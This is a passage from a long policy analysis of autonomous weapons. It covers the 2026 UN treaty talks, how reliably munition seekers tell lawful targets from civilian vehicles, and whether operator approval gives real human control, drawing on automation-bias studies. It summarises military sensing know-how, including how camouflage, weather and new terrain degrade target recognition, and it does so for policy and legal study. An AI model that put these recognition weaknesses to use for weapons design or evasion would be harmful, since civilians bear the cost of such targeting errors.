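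Delegates also disagreed about whether the listed measures were duties. Canada's delegate did not regard them as cumulative obligations, while the ICRC's delegate said all of them were required, even if the details varied. Bangladesh's delegate warned that phrases such as "can limit" could turn essential safeguards into options. The chair's suggestions no longer mentioned the number of engagements, which the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted to restore.

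Other passages were cut in the last two days. A United Nations transcript shows that on 3 September the chair removed a paragraph that some delegations found too much like treaty language. Austria regretted the removal because the paragraph dealt with manufacturing. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum and warned against further cuts, but more followed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version omits design and development, ethical considerations, and the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions.

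The loss of predictability and reliability from the adopted text matters most for munitions. The text appears to keep the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, but a state can hardly know whether it meets that standard without testing how predictably the seeker behaves. Human Rights Watch also objects that the text now refers only to the law of war. The chair's summary uses the slightly wider phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", and Britain's delegate had argued that similar wording would cover all relevant obligations.

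The group adopted its report by consensus. The official date is Friday 4 September because the chair stopped the clock that evening, but delegates finished in the early hours of Saturday. Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate put on record that the text created no new legal obligations and should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Austria's delegate, who later said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, still wanted the text to serve as the basis for negotiations. States therefore agreed on the text while holding opposing views of its purpose.

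### The October vote and the November conference

In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument. According to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews, 163 states supported it. The previous year's resolution had passed the full Assembly by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Support was very broad but hardly growing, and Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

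Fewer governments have committed to a binding treaty, though their number rose quickly. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties in August that were ready to negotiate on the experts' text. Human Rights Watch put the number at 70 in early September, a majority of the convention's 128 parties. The coalition's headline during the November conference was *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW decides by consensus, so one determined opponent can block a treaty there.

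The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into Saturday morning. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency citing Reuters. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations would not accept even the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

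The compromise gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots criticised a "watered-down mandate".

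Both reactions are reasonable. States have moved a step closer to writing an instrument, since the experts' earlier mandate covered only elements of one. But they have postponed the question that divided them, and any opponent can still block a binding protocol in 2028. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had named the General Assembly, where a majority can decide, as another place to start negotiations. States reached treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, but the United States and Russia joined neither.

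Britain supported the November compromise. In a parliamentary answer that UA.News reported in December, Luke Pollard said the experts would consider whether the law needs codification or development, and whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. Britain had previously held existing law to be sufficient. Agreeing to examine the question is a modest shift, but Pollard did not commit Britain to a treaty.

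### Four munitions under the two texts

Neither the ICRC's proposal nor the September text is binding, but the comparison below treats both as rules to show how much they differ. It assumes that the September text omits the ICRC's two additions, since neither the chair's summary nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions them.

| Munition | ICRC proposal of August 2026 | September 2026 text | What remains unclear |
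|---|---|---|---|
| Homes on radar emissions, such as Harpy | Limited: military radars only, with bounds on area and time | Limited | How long it may search before its users can no longer anticipate the effects |
| Searches for armour, such as Brimstone in indirect mode | Limited: tanks allowed, ordinary trucks excluded | Limited when it searches for a type of vehicle | Whether the text also covers a launch at a formation that the crew has chosen |
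| Completes an operator's attack with target lock | Untouched | Untouched if it cannot select targets itself | Whether an unused ability to select brings it under the rules |
| Recognises people and attacks them | Banned | Limited, with no specific ban | Whether such a weapon can ever comply with the law of war |

Harpy passes the ICRC's test on targets if its profile contains only military radars. An airport radar that also serves an air force would be a military objective only because of its use, so the ICRC would exclude it as a target. The ban on weapons aimed at people does not apply to Harpy because a radio signal triggers the attack, even though the warhead may kill the radar's crew. It is harder to judge whether a search of several hours would break the rule on anticipating effects, because neither text sets a time limit.

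Whether the definition covers Brimstone depends largely on what the chair told delegates on the last evening, recorded in a United Nations transcript. He said that the definition is based on what a system "is capable of", whatever its purpose or primary function. He also said that a "specific group of targets" in the text means a group that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. If the system chooses within a general class of targets, the definition covers it.

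This is close to the American distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank, and it raises the problem of the column on the road again. A Brimstone can search for any armour within its limits, so the capability test covers it on every launch. Yet firing it at a formation the crew has identified seems to meet the exception. The two remarks fit together best if the exception covers only munitions that can do no more than divide up a group of vehicles that people have selected. Even this reading is hard to apply to the American sensor fuzed weapon if a pilot drops it blindly.

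If the rules cover Brimstone, they may require little beyond what the RAF already did. The missile's search limits and self-destruct setting fit the December 2025 wording on area and deactivation. The original missile would fail the ICRC's 2021 demand for supervision, because it has no data link. The ICRC's restriction on targets would matter more in practice, because it would bar an air force from sending the missile to search for pickup trucks, which testers have fired later Brimstones at.

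A drone with only target lock falls outside both texts, even if its target is an individual soldier, because the ICRC's ban applies only to autonomous weapons. The chair's capability test could cover a drone whose software can also select targets, even if the operator never uses that ability. Other classifications differ for similar reasons. Sari (2026), a legal working paper, lists Harop with weapons that engage without operator input, although its maker emphasises the operator's role. The listing would be correct under the chair's test if Harop has the radar-homing mode that some sources describe.

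The two texts differ most over munitions that recognise people in order to attack them. The ICRC would ban these from development onwards, whereas under the September text a state could still argue that some uses are lawful, perhaps against a trench line far from any village. The ICRC's objection is that a soldier in that trench may be wounded and therefore protected from attack. The ban would still allow software that recognises people in order to avoid them, because it covers only what triggers an attack and what the target profile represents. A manufacturer might try to get around the ban with a target profile for motorcycles, which are objects, but the ICRC's rule on targets would exclude them because they are not military objectives by nature.

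## Can a munition tell a lawful target from other objects?

The four views on autonomous modes differ on how well a munition recognises its target, how much control an operator has in practice, how armed forces have used these weapons in combat, and whether limits on them hold after export. Recognition affects the other three. If a seeker almost never accepted the wrong object as a target, it would matter much less whether an operator was watching or who had bought the weapon.

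### Aim, class and lawfulness

Published success rates often leave it unclear whether they measure if the munition hits the object it is homing on, if it classifies that object correctly, or if the law allows an attack on that object at that moment. A missile can accurately hit a tractor that its seeker has misclassified. Even if it correctly classifies and hits a tank, the attack may still be unlawful because the crew is surrendering.

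In 2005 the RAF fired 22 Brimstones and scored 21 hits. This mainly measures aim, since the published results mention no civilian vehicles on the range. The sample is also small. If every missile had the same chance of hitting, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hit rate would be about 77 to 99.9 per cent. Mulholland listed urban environments among the future tasks for the seeker's software, which suggests that the RAF did not consider the 2006 version ready for towns.

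*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of work on radar images, divides recognition into detection, which locates the places in a large image that may contain a target, and classification, which determines what is at each place. Software can do both correctly without establishing whether an object is a lawful target.

In October 2019, for example, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near Barisha in Syria. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone video and other images, detected a nearby vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm workers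 driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, but this could not establish whether the men inside were lawful targets, which is disputed. A person ordered this strike, so it was not an autonomous attack, but a munition with "vehicle" as its target profile would have had no more information about them.

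### The same seeker in a desert and in a town

How often a munition strikes the wrong thing depends on what is in the search area as well as on the seeker. In a hypothetical example, a seeker accepts 95 per cent of the armoured vehicles it scans and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of all other vehicles. All the armoured vehicles belong to the enemy, and all the others are civilian.

| | Column in the desert | Town |
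|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles present | 20 | 2 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 2 lorries | 200 cars, vans and lorries |
| Armoured vehicles accepted, on average | 19 | 1.9 |
| Civilian vehicles accepted, on average | 0.1 | 10 |
| Civilian share of all accepted objects | About 0.5% | About 84% |

The seeker is the same in both columns. In the desert, nearly everything it accepts is a tank or another armoured vehicle. In the town, about five in every six objects it accepts are civilian, because there are many more civilian vehicles that it can mistake for targets.

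People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), a paper on software that inspects structures, compares the effect to medical testing for a rare disease. Even if the test is very accurate, most people who test positive may be healthy.

If the seeker accepts a share *d* of armoured vehicles and a share *f* of civilian ones, and the search area holds *A* armoured and *C* civilian vehicles, then civilian vehicles make up *fC* / (*fC* + *dA*) of the objects it accepts. The town has 100 civilian vehicles for each armoured one and the desert has one for every ten, so the ratio of civilian to armoured vehicles is a thousand times higher in the town. To bring the civilian share of accepted objects there down to 0.5 per cent, the designers would have to cut the false acceptance rate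 a thousandfold, from one civilian vehicle in 20 to one in 20,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the seeker had reached that rate, they would have to test it on about 60,000 civilian vehicles without it accepting any.

The desert figure understates the risk to the two lorries, each of which still has a 5 per cent chance of matching the profile. If the crew fires enough missiles to attack everything that matches, about one attack in ten will hit at least one lorry, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, since a seeker that mistakes one lorry for a tank is likely to make the same mistake with another of the same model.

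Supporters of autonomous modes can accept all of this, because it is an argument for choosing the search area carefully. The Sebha salvo in Libya seems to have been close to the desert case. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, the journalist Katrina Manson describes American planners applying similar reasoning to the Pacific. In a marked-off stretch of sea that commercial ships have had time to leave, they would accept software that can detect something but not tell which ship it is. They would be much more cautious in a city. The reasoning is sound as long as the sea is empty, but a fishing boat whose crew missed the warning would be in the same position as the lorries.

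The example also supports a proposal in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) to keep loitering munitions that work as autonomous weapons out of populated areas. A seeker would have to be at least hundreds of times better to weaken the case for that rule.

### What radar, infrared and cameras can sense

Published descriptions of seekers mention three main kinds of sensor for finding vehicles. Each measures a different physical property, and a designer can combine them.

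| Sensor | What it measures | Where it helps | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Reflected radio waves, which give distance, size, rough shape and movement | At night and through cloud or smoke | Colours, painted markings, flags and gestures |
| Infrared | Heat from engines, bodies and sun-warmed surfaces | At night, and for finding people in the open | Most markings, and vehicles about as warm as the ground |
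| Camera | Visible light | Markings, flags, clothing and gestures, at close range and in good light | Almost everything in darkness, thick smoke or cloud |

No sensor on these munitions measures legal status, though a sensor can sometimes pick up a clue to it. A camera close to a tank could record a white flag or raised hands, and an infrared sensor could show that people have climbed out. The software would still need to recognise these signs and treat them as a reason not to attack. A munition whose radar seeker checks only for the shape of a tank would continue its attack.

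A crew too badly wounded to fight is protected from attack, but it is even harder to recognise, because its tank can look just like one that has stopped to take aim. A person watching the video might not be able to tell the difference either, but may have seen the tank get hit a minute earlier or heard over the radio that its crew was asking for help.

Captured vehicles pose a different problem, because a target profile for a T-72 fits the tank whichever side is using it. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, and each has captured some from the other. Painted markings can help if a camera is close enough and mud has not covered them. Otherwise, someone has to know where friendly units are, which is why Brimstone has a start-of-search setting.

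Even a perfect image may not be enough to tell a military lorry from a civilian one. Many military vehicles, especially European-made lorries, share their chassis and the general look of their cabs with civilian models from makers such as Iveco, Tatra and Kamaz, according to *Quantum-Cognitive Tunnelling Neural Networks for Military-Civilian Vehicle Classification and Sentiment Analysis* (2025). Armed forces also take civilian vehicles for military use.

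Infrared sensors and cameras can detect bystanders in the open, but not people in a cellar or behind a wall. Proportionality also depends on how much the tank matters in the battle around it, which no sensor measures. A designer could program a munition to abort its attack whenever it detects a person near the target. This would spare some bystanders, but it would replace a judgement about proportionality with a fixed rule, and enemy soldiers walking beside the tank would also trigger it.

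Distance makes it harder to tell a target from other objects. Objects could be as small as three pixels in some of the drone video that Maven analysed. Manson told Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that practised analysts could tell a weapon on a person's shoulder from a shopping basket, but an early algorithm could not. Microsoft, which was working on that algorithm, reduced the algorithm's classes to "people" and "vehicles". Manson said later versions improved.

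Another approach is to give the munition information that its own sensor cannot collect. Britton, Manchanda and Salmond of QinetiQ, a British defence company, proposed this in *Close Integration of Weapon and Targeting Sensors* (2005). They expected rules of engagement to change the seeker's task from attacking "a valid target" to attacking "the nominated target". In their scheme, a surveillance aircraft maps the vehicles and other objects in an area, and a person marks one of them as the target. The munition makes its own map when it arrives and compares the two. The software then calculates which object is most likely the marked one and gives that match a confidence level. A force could forbid an attack below a certain level, and could also mark objects that the munition must avoid.

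A person chooses the target and the munition only has to pick it out from the other objects in front of it, which makes the attack semi-autonomous. Britton and colleagues recognised that the target may drive out of the search area during a flight of several minutes, so the munition needs a late update over a data link. The scheme also does not work for a munition sent to find vehicles nobody has seen.

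### How recognition holds up when conditions change

Armed forces publish little about how often their seekers confuse one object with another. Researchers outside the weapons programmes have published tests on image collections, several of them at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. These tests show what kinds of change cause errors, but not the error rate of any fielded weapon.

In one test, software often identified military vehicles from radar images showing only the ground around them. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used a well-known set of aerial radar images of ten vehicle types, about 99 per cent of which software regularly identifies correctly. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and retrained the software. It still identified the correct type 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent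 for guessing, because the ground around each type looked similar in the training and test images.

Shaya then tested the effect of changing the background, using images of 40 civilian vehicle models. Software trained on two plain scenes scored 96.8 per cent on new images from those scenes, but 22.8 per cent in a factory area, a town and a wood. When Shaya removed the background, the score in the new places rose to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors. Accuracy also fell with a change in viewing angle, averaging 57 per cent when the test images were 15 degrees from the nearest angle used in training and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

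These percentages overstate the danger in one respect. Much of the error in a test with 40 civilian models may come from confusing one van with another, and a munition that searches for tanks does not need to distinguish between vans. But the results are a good reason to distrust a high score from a single test range, at least for software that learns from images, because part of the score may depend on features of that range.

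Shaya also reports what happened when the training images covered most vehicle types at the test angle but left out a few. At a 45-degree gap, the software recognised the missing types only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type was covered at that angle. It mistook most images of the missing types for types it had been trained on at that angle. The software had to pick one of the 40 models, whereas a seeker can be designed to reject anything unfamiliar. Even so, a target library with many tanks and little farm machinery could lead a seeker to mistake civilian farm machinery for tanks.

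Infrared software also does worse in new settings. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find vehicles in heat images taken from drones, without distinguishing between types. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), a 0-to-100 scale that combines how many objects the software finds, how many false alarms it raises and how accurately it outlines each object. The detector scored 63.3 on familiar image collections, 50.8 on a new but similar one, and 25.6 on one filmed from much lower altitudes.

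When the researchers added real infrared images from the new collections to the training, the scores rose to 67.5 and 52.3. Retraining can therefore recover much of the loss, if someone can gather suitable images first. American teams did something similar in 2022. Manson says Maven's software was not adapted to snow, tanks or Ukraine when Russia invaded, so the teams collected more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight. A force with good access to images can adapt quickly, but it may make its first attacks in a new place before it has done so.

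*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book on Maven, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. It also reports that the algorithms performed poorly on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. The evidence on damaged tanks is thin, with no figures, but the problem matters because a munition that mistakes a wreck for a working tank may be wasted or strike people who have come to rescue the crew.

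Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, simulated rain and snow by covering photographs of 18 types of military vehicle with small grey marks. They compared versions of CLIP, a general model that learned to match pictures with text. Extra training on the military photographs raised one version's accuracy on clear images from 55.6 to 88 per cent. But the share of that accuracy it kept in snow, averaged over every level of cover from none to total, fell from 54 to 36 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 per cent before the extra training and 32 per cent after it. A test on clear images alone would therefore have overstated how much the training helped.

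Scattered marks reduced accuracy more than solid ones. With about 80 per cent of the picture covered, another version of the model lost 60 percentage points of accuracy when the marks were rain and 22 when they were broad vertical bars. However, real snow is rarely that opaque, and the dataset had only about 50 photographs of each vehicle type.

Camouflage is a harder test because the enemy chooses it. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 86.6 on similar photographs and 56.8 on 303 real photographs of vehicles under branches, nets or special coverings. Using an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training photographs raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 without lowering the score on uncamouflaged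 ones. Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, with the vehicle still plainly visible. The detector mainly confused similar types of vehicle.

That kind of error can be serious, since the types included the German Leopard 2 and the Russian T-90, which might be on opposite sides. If the software misses a camouflaged tank, the force loses an opportunity and perhaps a munition, but no civilian is harmed.

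*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a general image model on 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three videos of the war in Ukraine. The model classified 81 per cent correctly in the first video, 45 per cent in the second and 88 per cent in the third, so an average would be a poor guide to its performance on the second. The researchers link the difference to video quality. The sample is small. The model also had no special training for the task, so a purpose-built system should do better.

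None of these studies measured how often software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank, which is the most important number in the invented example. The camouflage and weather tests used only military vehicles, Shaya's test in new scenes used only civilian ones, and the infrared detector put all vehicles in one class. Designers can make this mistake less common by requiring a closer match before the munition attacks, but the munition will then overlook more tanks. The studies give good reason to expect that a rate measured in one place will not hold in another, but they cannot show whether a particular munition would mistake 5 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks or 0.05 per cent.

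### People make mistakes too

Supporters of autonomy reply that critics compare the machine with a perfect soldier. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and short of time, and they have attacked civilians and their own side in many wars. Manson says that before Maven, as many as five people watched a single drone feed all day and still missed a lot. Some people who worked on Maven hoped it would reduce such mistakes. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's public account of the programme, describes improving the models to match or exceed human detection. People also make errors because of AI, as when participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) abandoned their own identification of an aircraft to follow a computer's advice.

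The reply is fair, and a munition does not have to be perfect to be better than the alternative. But software that finds objects as well as people do may still be worse than they are at picking lawful targets. The Barisha strike shows how different these tasks can be.

A fair comparison would put the munition and human operators through the same simulated and live attacks, on ground and in weather new to both. The scenes would contain enemy, friendly and civilian vehicles in realistic proportions. Some would include a surrendering crew, a captured tank or a family beside the road, so that holding fire was sometimes correct. Both could hold fire in any scene. The munition would have only its seeker and its crew's settings. The operators would have the video, radio reports, time pressure and jamming they could expect in war, along with any software that normally helps them.

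Testers would count missed tanks separately from attacks on civilians, friendly troops and protected soldiers, because a single accuracy score would combine these errors. They would also report results separately for each kind of place and weather. Every copy of a munition runs the same software, so a fault that appears only in snow could affect many munitions at once. Crews also share habits, but they are less likely to all make the same mistake at the same time.

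Even to show that a munition wrongly attacks fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 encounters without an error. Simulation could supply many of these encounters if live trials confirmed that the simulated images were realistic.

No armed force seems to have published a comparison like this. The result would probably vary with the place. Against a column of tanks on open ground, a good seeker might do at least as well as a hurried crew. In a town, an operator with a clear picture and a few minutes to watch would have a large advantage, because the seeker cannot detect much of what makes a target lawful there.

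## Does an operator in the loop control the attack?

With an operator in the loop, no attack goes ahead unless a person approves that target. However, the operator is not guaranteed a clear picture or a few minutes to watch, and may approve the target after only two seconds. People who think approval is enough to control the attack assume that the operator is in a position to refuse.

### What the operator needs

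Suppose a loitering munition's software finds a vehicle, draws a box around it on a soldier's screen and labels it a tank. To control the attack, the soldier first needs a view clear enough to check the label. If the vehicle is only a dozen pixels wide, the soldier can only accept or reject the label without checking it.

The soldier also needs to know what is around the vehicle. The munition's camera may show the tank and the field behind it but not the clinic across the road. Someone else usually has to provide this information, perhaps from a second drone or a patrol that passed through that morning.

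Operators have less time to check each target when they control several munitions at once. Bode and Watts quote the Polish manufacturer WB Group as claiming that one operator can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once in coordinated attacks. If all ten find targets within the same minute, the operator has an average of six seconds to check each one. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement becomes a matter of procedure when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

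Finally, the soldier must be able to refuse or abort an attack. This requires a link to the weapon, an abort function, and the authority to use them. A soldier whose superiors treat every refusal as a failure is less free to refuse, even if the equipment allows it.

In an attack on a vehicle, tactical details are hard to separate from legal questions. Whether the object next to the tank is a bus is a tactical detail, but it may also be the main legal question. This makes it hard to achieve the ideal described in Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, in which users leave "technical and tactical minutiae" to the system and spend more time on questions such as compliance with the law of war.

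### What Bode and Watts found in 24 munitions

The 2023 study by Bode and Watts is the best-known attempt to find out how much control operators have over loitering munitions. It covers 24 models from ten countries. Bode and Watts chose eight Israeli and four American models to represent the established manufacturers, and added models from newer producers such as Turkey and Poland. They looked for munitions that had been used in combat, but also included some that never entered service, such as Britain's Fire Shadow. They left out Iranian models because information was scarce and analysts disagree about whether they are loitering munitions. The selection is reasonable for describing a trend, but it isn't random, so its proportions may not hold for loitering munitions in general.

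Bode and Watts wrote a descriptive entry on each munition, covering its users, range, sensors, warhead and history. Each entry has separate headings for autonomous attack, autonomous flight and the operator's part in targeting. Bode and Watts did not score the munitions or turn their features into numbers.

All 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts studied appeared to have some automated navigation. Most manufacturers describe a role for operator approval, and a majority of the munitions also had an abort function, at least on paper. Advertisements or other descriptions of at least eight mentioned software that recognises targets or objects. Bode and Watts concluded that the quality of human control was uncertain, and that autonomous and automated technology already appeared to have reduced it.

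The evidence better supports the claim that human control is uncertain than the claim that it has declined. Showing a decline would require comparing what operators knew and did before and after the technology arrived, and Bode and Watts observed no operators. They also write that the munitions they examined appear to have a latent ability to select and strike targets without further human intervention. Counting eight munitions with recognition software does not establish this, since software can recognise a tank without being able to start an attack on it.

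Manufacturers' marketing adds to the confusion. WB Group advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode" for Warmate, but it works on selected targets, which sounds like target lock. Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker fully autonomous but says in the same sentence that it strikes targets an operator has designated. Harpy does select its own targets but is not among the eight, presumably because it matches radio signals and needs no image recognition.

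Bode and Watts acknowledge these problems. They worked from brochures, government press releases, news reports, earlier catalogues and social media, and preferred material from manufacturers and ministries when available, which excludes some rumours but lets in more advertising. They also quote a warning that manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy to customers and downplay it before the United Nations. In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, which contains the full entries, Watts and Bode (2023) add that they had neither used the weapons nor seen them tested.

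Information about a munition's sensors can be unreliable, as it is for Taiwan's Chien Hsiang. The catalogue of April 2023 lists cameras among its sensors, alongside a seeker for radar signals, but the report published a month later puts it among the munitions that have no such camera. An operator might be able to inspect the target if the catalogue is right, but not if the report is.

### Do people accept a machine's wrong advice?

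Operators with good information may still fail to use it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's judgement, for instance by accepting a wrong identification. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. Most then received advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

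People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much. The effect levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. But real expertise was rare in the sample, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

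In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that in the easier trials, wrong advice from the AI led cadets to switch to the wrong answer 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the others 18.2 per cent of the time (15.0 to 21.3). These figures are adjusted for differences such as sex, age and practice scores.

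The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and treats this as algorithm aversion. That figure probably includes many trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to reject. Each participant had five easier trials, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice. The paper counts 516, which seems to include nearly all of them, but describes these as trials in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer. For the same reason, the 8.3 and 18.2 per cent figures probably understate how often wrong advice overturned a right answer, since some participants were wrong before they received it.

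Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. The paper interprets this as a sign of well-judged trust. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the result also suggests that a manufacturer's claims about testing can sway trained people.

The study can't establish that training made the cadets more careful. West Point selects its students, and they were already better at the task, getting 77 per cent right during practice compared with 52 per cent for the comparison group. They also took the test three years after that group, and fewer than half of the cadets the researchers contacted completed it.

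In a larger study, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was widest when expected civilian harm was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

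The result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to AI. It is weaker evidence that they check what they approve, because it compares their responses to two sources of recommendations. A soldier who approved every recommendation from both sources without checking would show no bias towards the machine. The effect of the extra detail is also ambiguous. According to the abstract, it led to more thoughtful evaluation, but *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding encouraged misplaced trust.

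People may also behave differently in a war. The paper, in a passage quoted in the comments under Schneier's post, mentions reports that Israeli operators in Gaza took as little as 20 seconds to approve targets suggested by Lavender, an AI system that searches for suspected fighters. *What is Human in Judgment?* says the early reports of decisions within seconds are probably wrong, and attributes the system's use to the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. On either account, the individual operator may have decided little.

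In other experiments, the Australian Army Research Centre put people through realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and found that some may give an AI's information no weight.

In the aircraft experiments, participants made their own identification before they saw any advice. A soldier who sees a box already labelled "tank" has not made an independent identification first, and may be easier to mislead. Better software may make the problem worse. An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people missed more errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Horowitz (2026) expects that overconfidence can also turn into underconfidence as a technology improves, producing "trust gaps".

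Even so, a fallible operator can be worth having. The seeker in the invented town accepted about ten civilian vehicles as targets. If an operator had to approve each attack and accepted wrong suggestions as often as the cadets did, about one of the ten attacks would go ahead, or about two at the general public's rate. These rates come from trials in which participants looked at pictures of aircraft and could see enough to work out the right answer. They may not apply to vehicles on a poor video feed, and an operator who could not see enough might stop hardly any of the ten attacks.

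### When people have been right and wrong

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Bode and Watts describe the opposite failure in Iraq in 2003, when American Patriot air-defence units accepted their system's mistaken identifications and shot down friendly aircraft. They use those cases to show how hard it is to question a machine under pressure.

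In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine air-defence incidents alongside accidents with Tesla cars and Boeing and Airbus aircraft. They think better training, design and procedures can reduce automation bias. That is plausible, but the Vincennes case shows that it would be a mistake to train people simply to distrust the machine.

People can also make mistakes that no machine caused. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) recalls leading an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

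Ramos had several sources that all agreed, which most operators of a loitering munition cannot expect. He thinks software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have helped, but he still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat. His case does not prove that a person would do better than a machine there. He told his commander at once that the decision had been his, which shows what he means by responsibility.

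The most famous example of a person correctly overruling a machine comes from nuclear early warning. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite alert about a handful of American missiles was false, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few. He had a few minutes, some knowledge beyond the satellite data, and the authority to report a false alarm. Comparable cases with missiles and drones are hard to find, perhaps because attacks that operators call off seldom make the news. The known record may therefore make human judgement look worse than it is.

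### The case for laser and video control

Defenders of operator control can fairly say that much of this criticism concerns bad designs. It hardly applies to a Tornado crew that follows a truck for 20 minutes before marking it with a laser.

Laser guidance also makes the attack depend on continued human effort. A missile that relies only on the laser loses its guidance if the crew stop marking the target, whereas a munition that homes by itself after approval continues its attack unless the operator intervenes. A distracted operator or a broken link can therefore disrupt the first kind of attack but allow the second to continue. Laser guidance is not a perfect safeguard, because a missile that loses it can still cause harm where it lands.

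Video control can also give an operator a real choice. Bode and Watts point out that a Harop operator chooses the area where the munition will wait, can redirect it in flight, inspects the target and can abort the attack. An operator whose munition has circled a compound for half an hour may know who has come and gone. Though they are critics, Bode and Watts want states to keep and strengthen direct human assessment of each target in real time.

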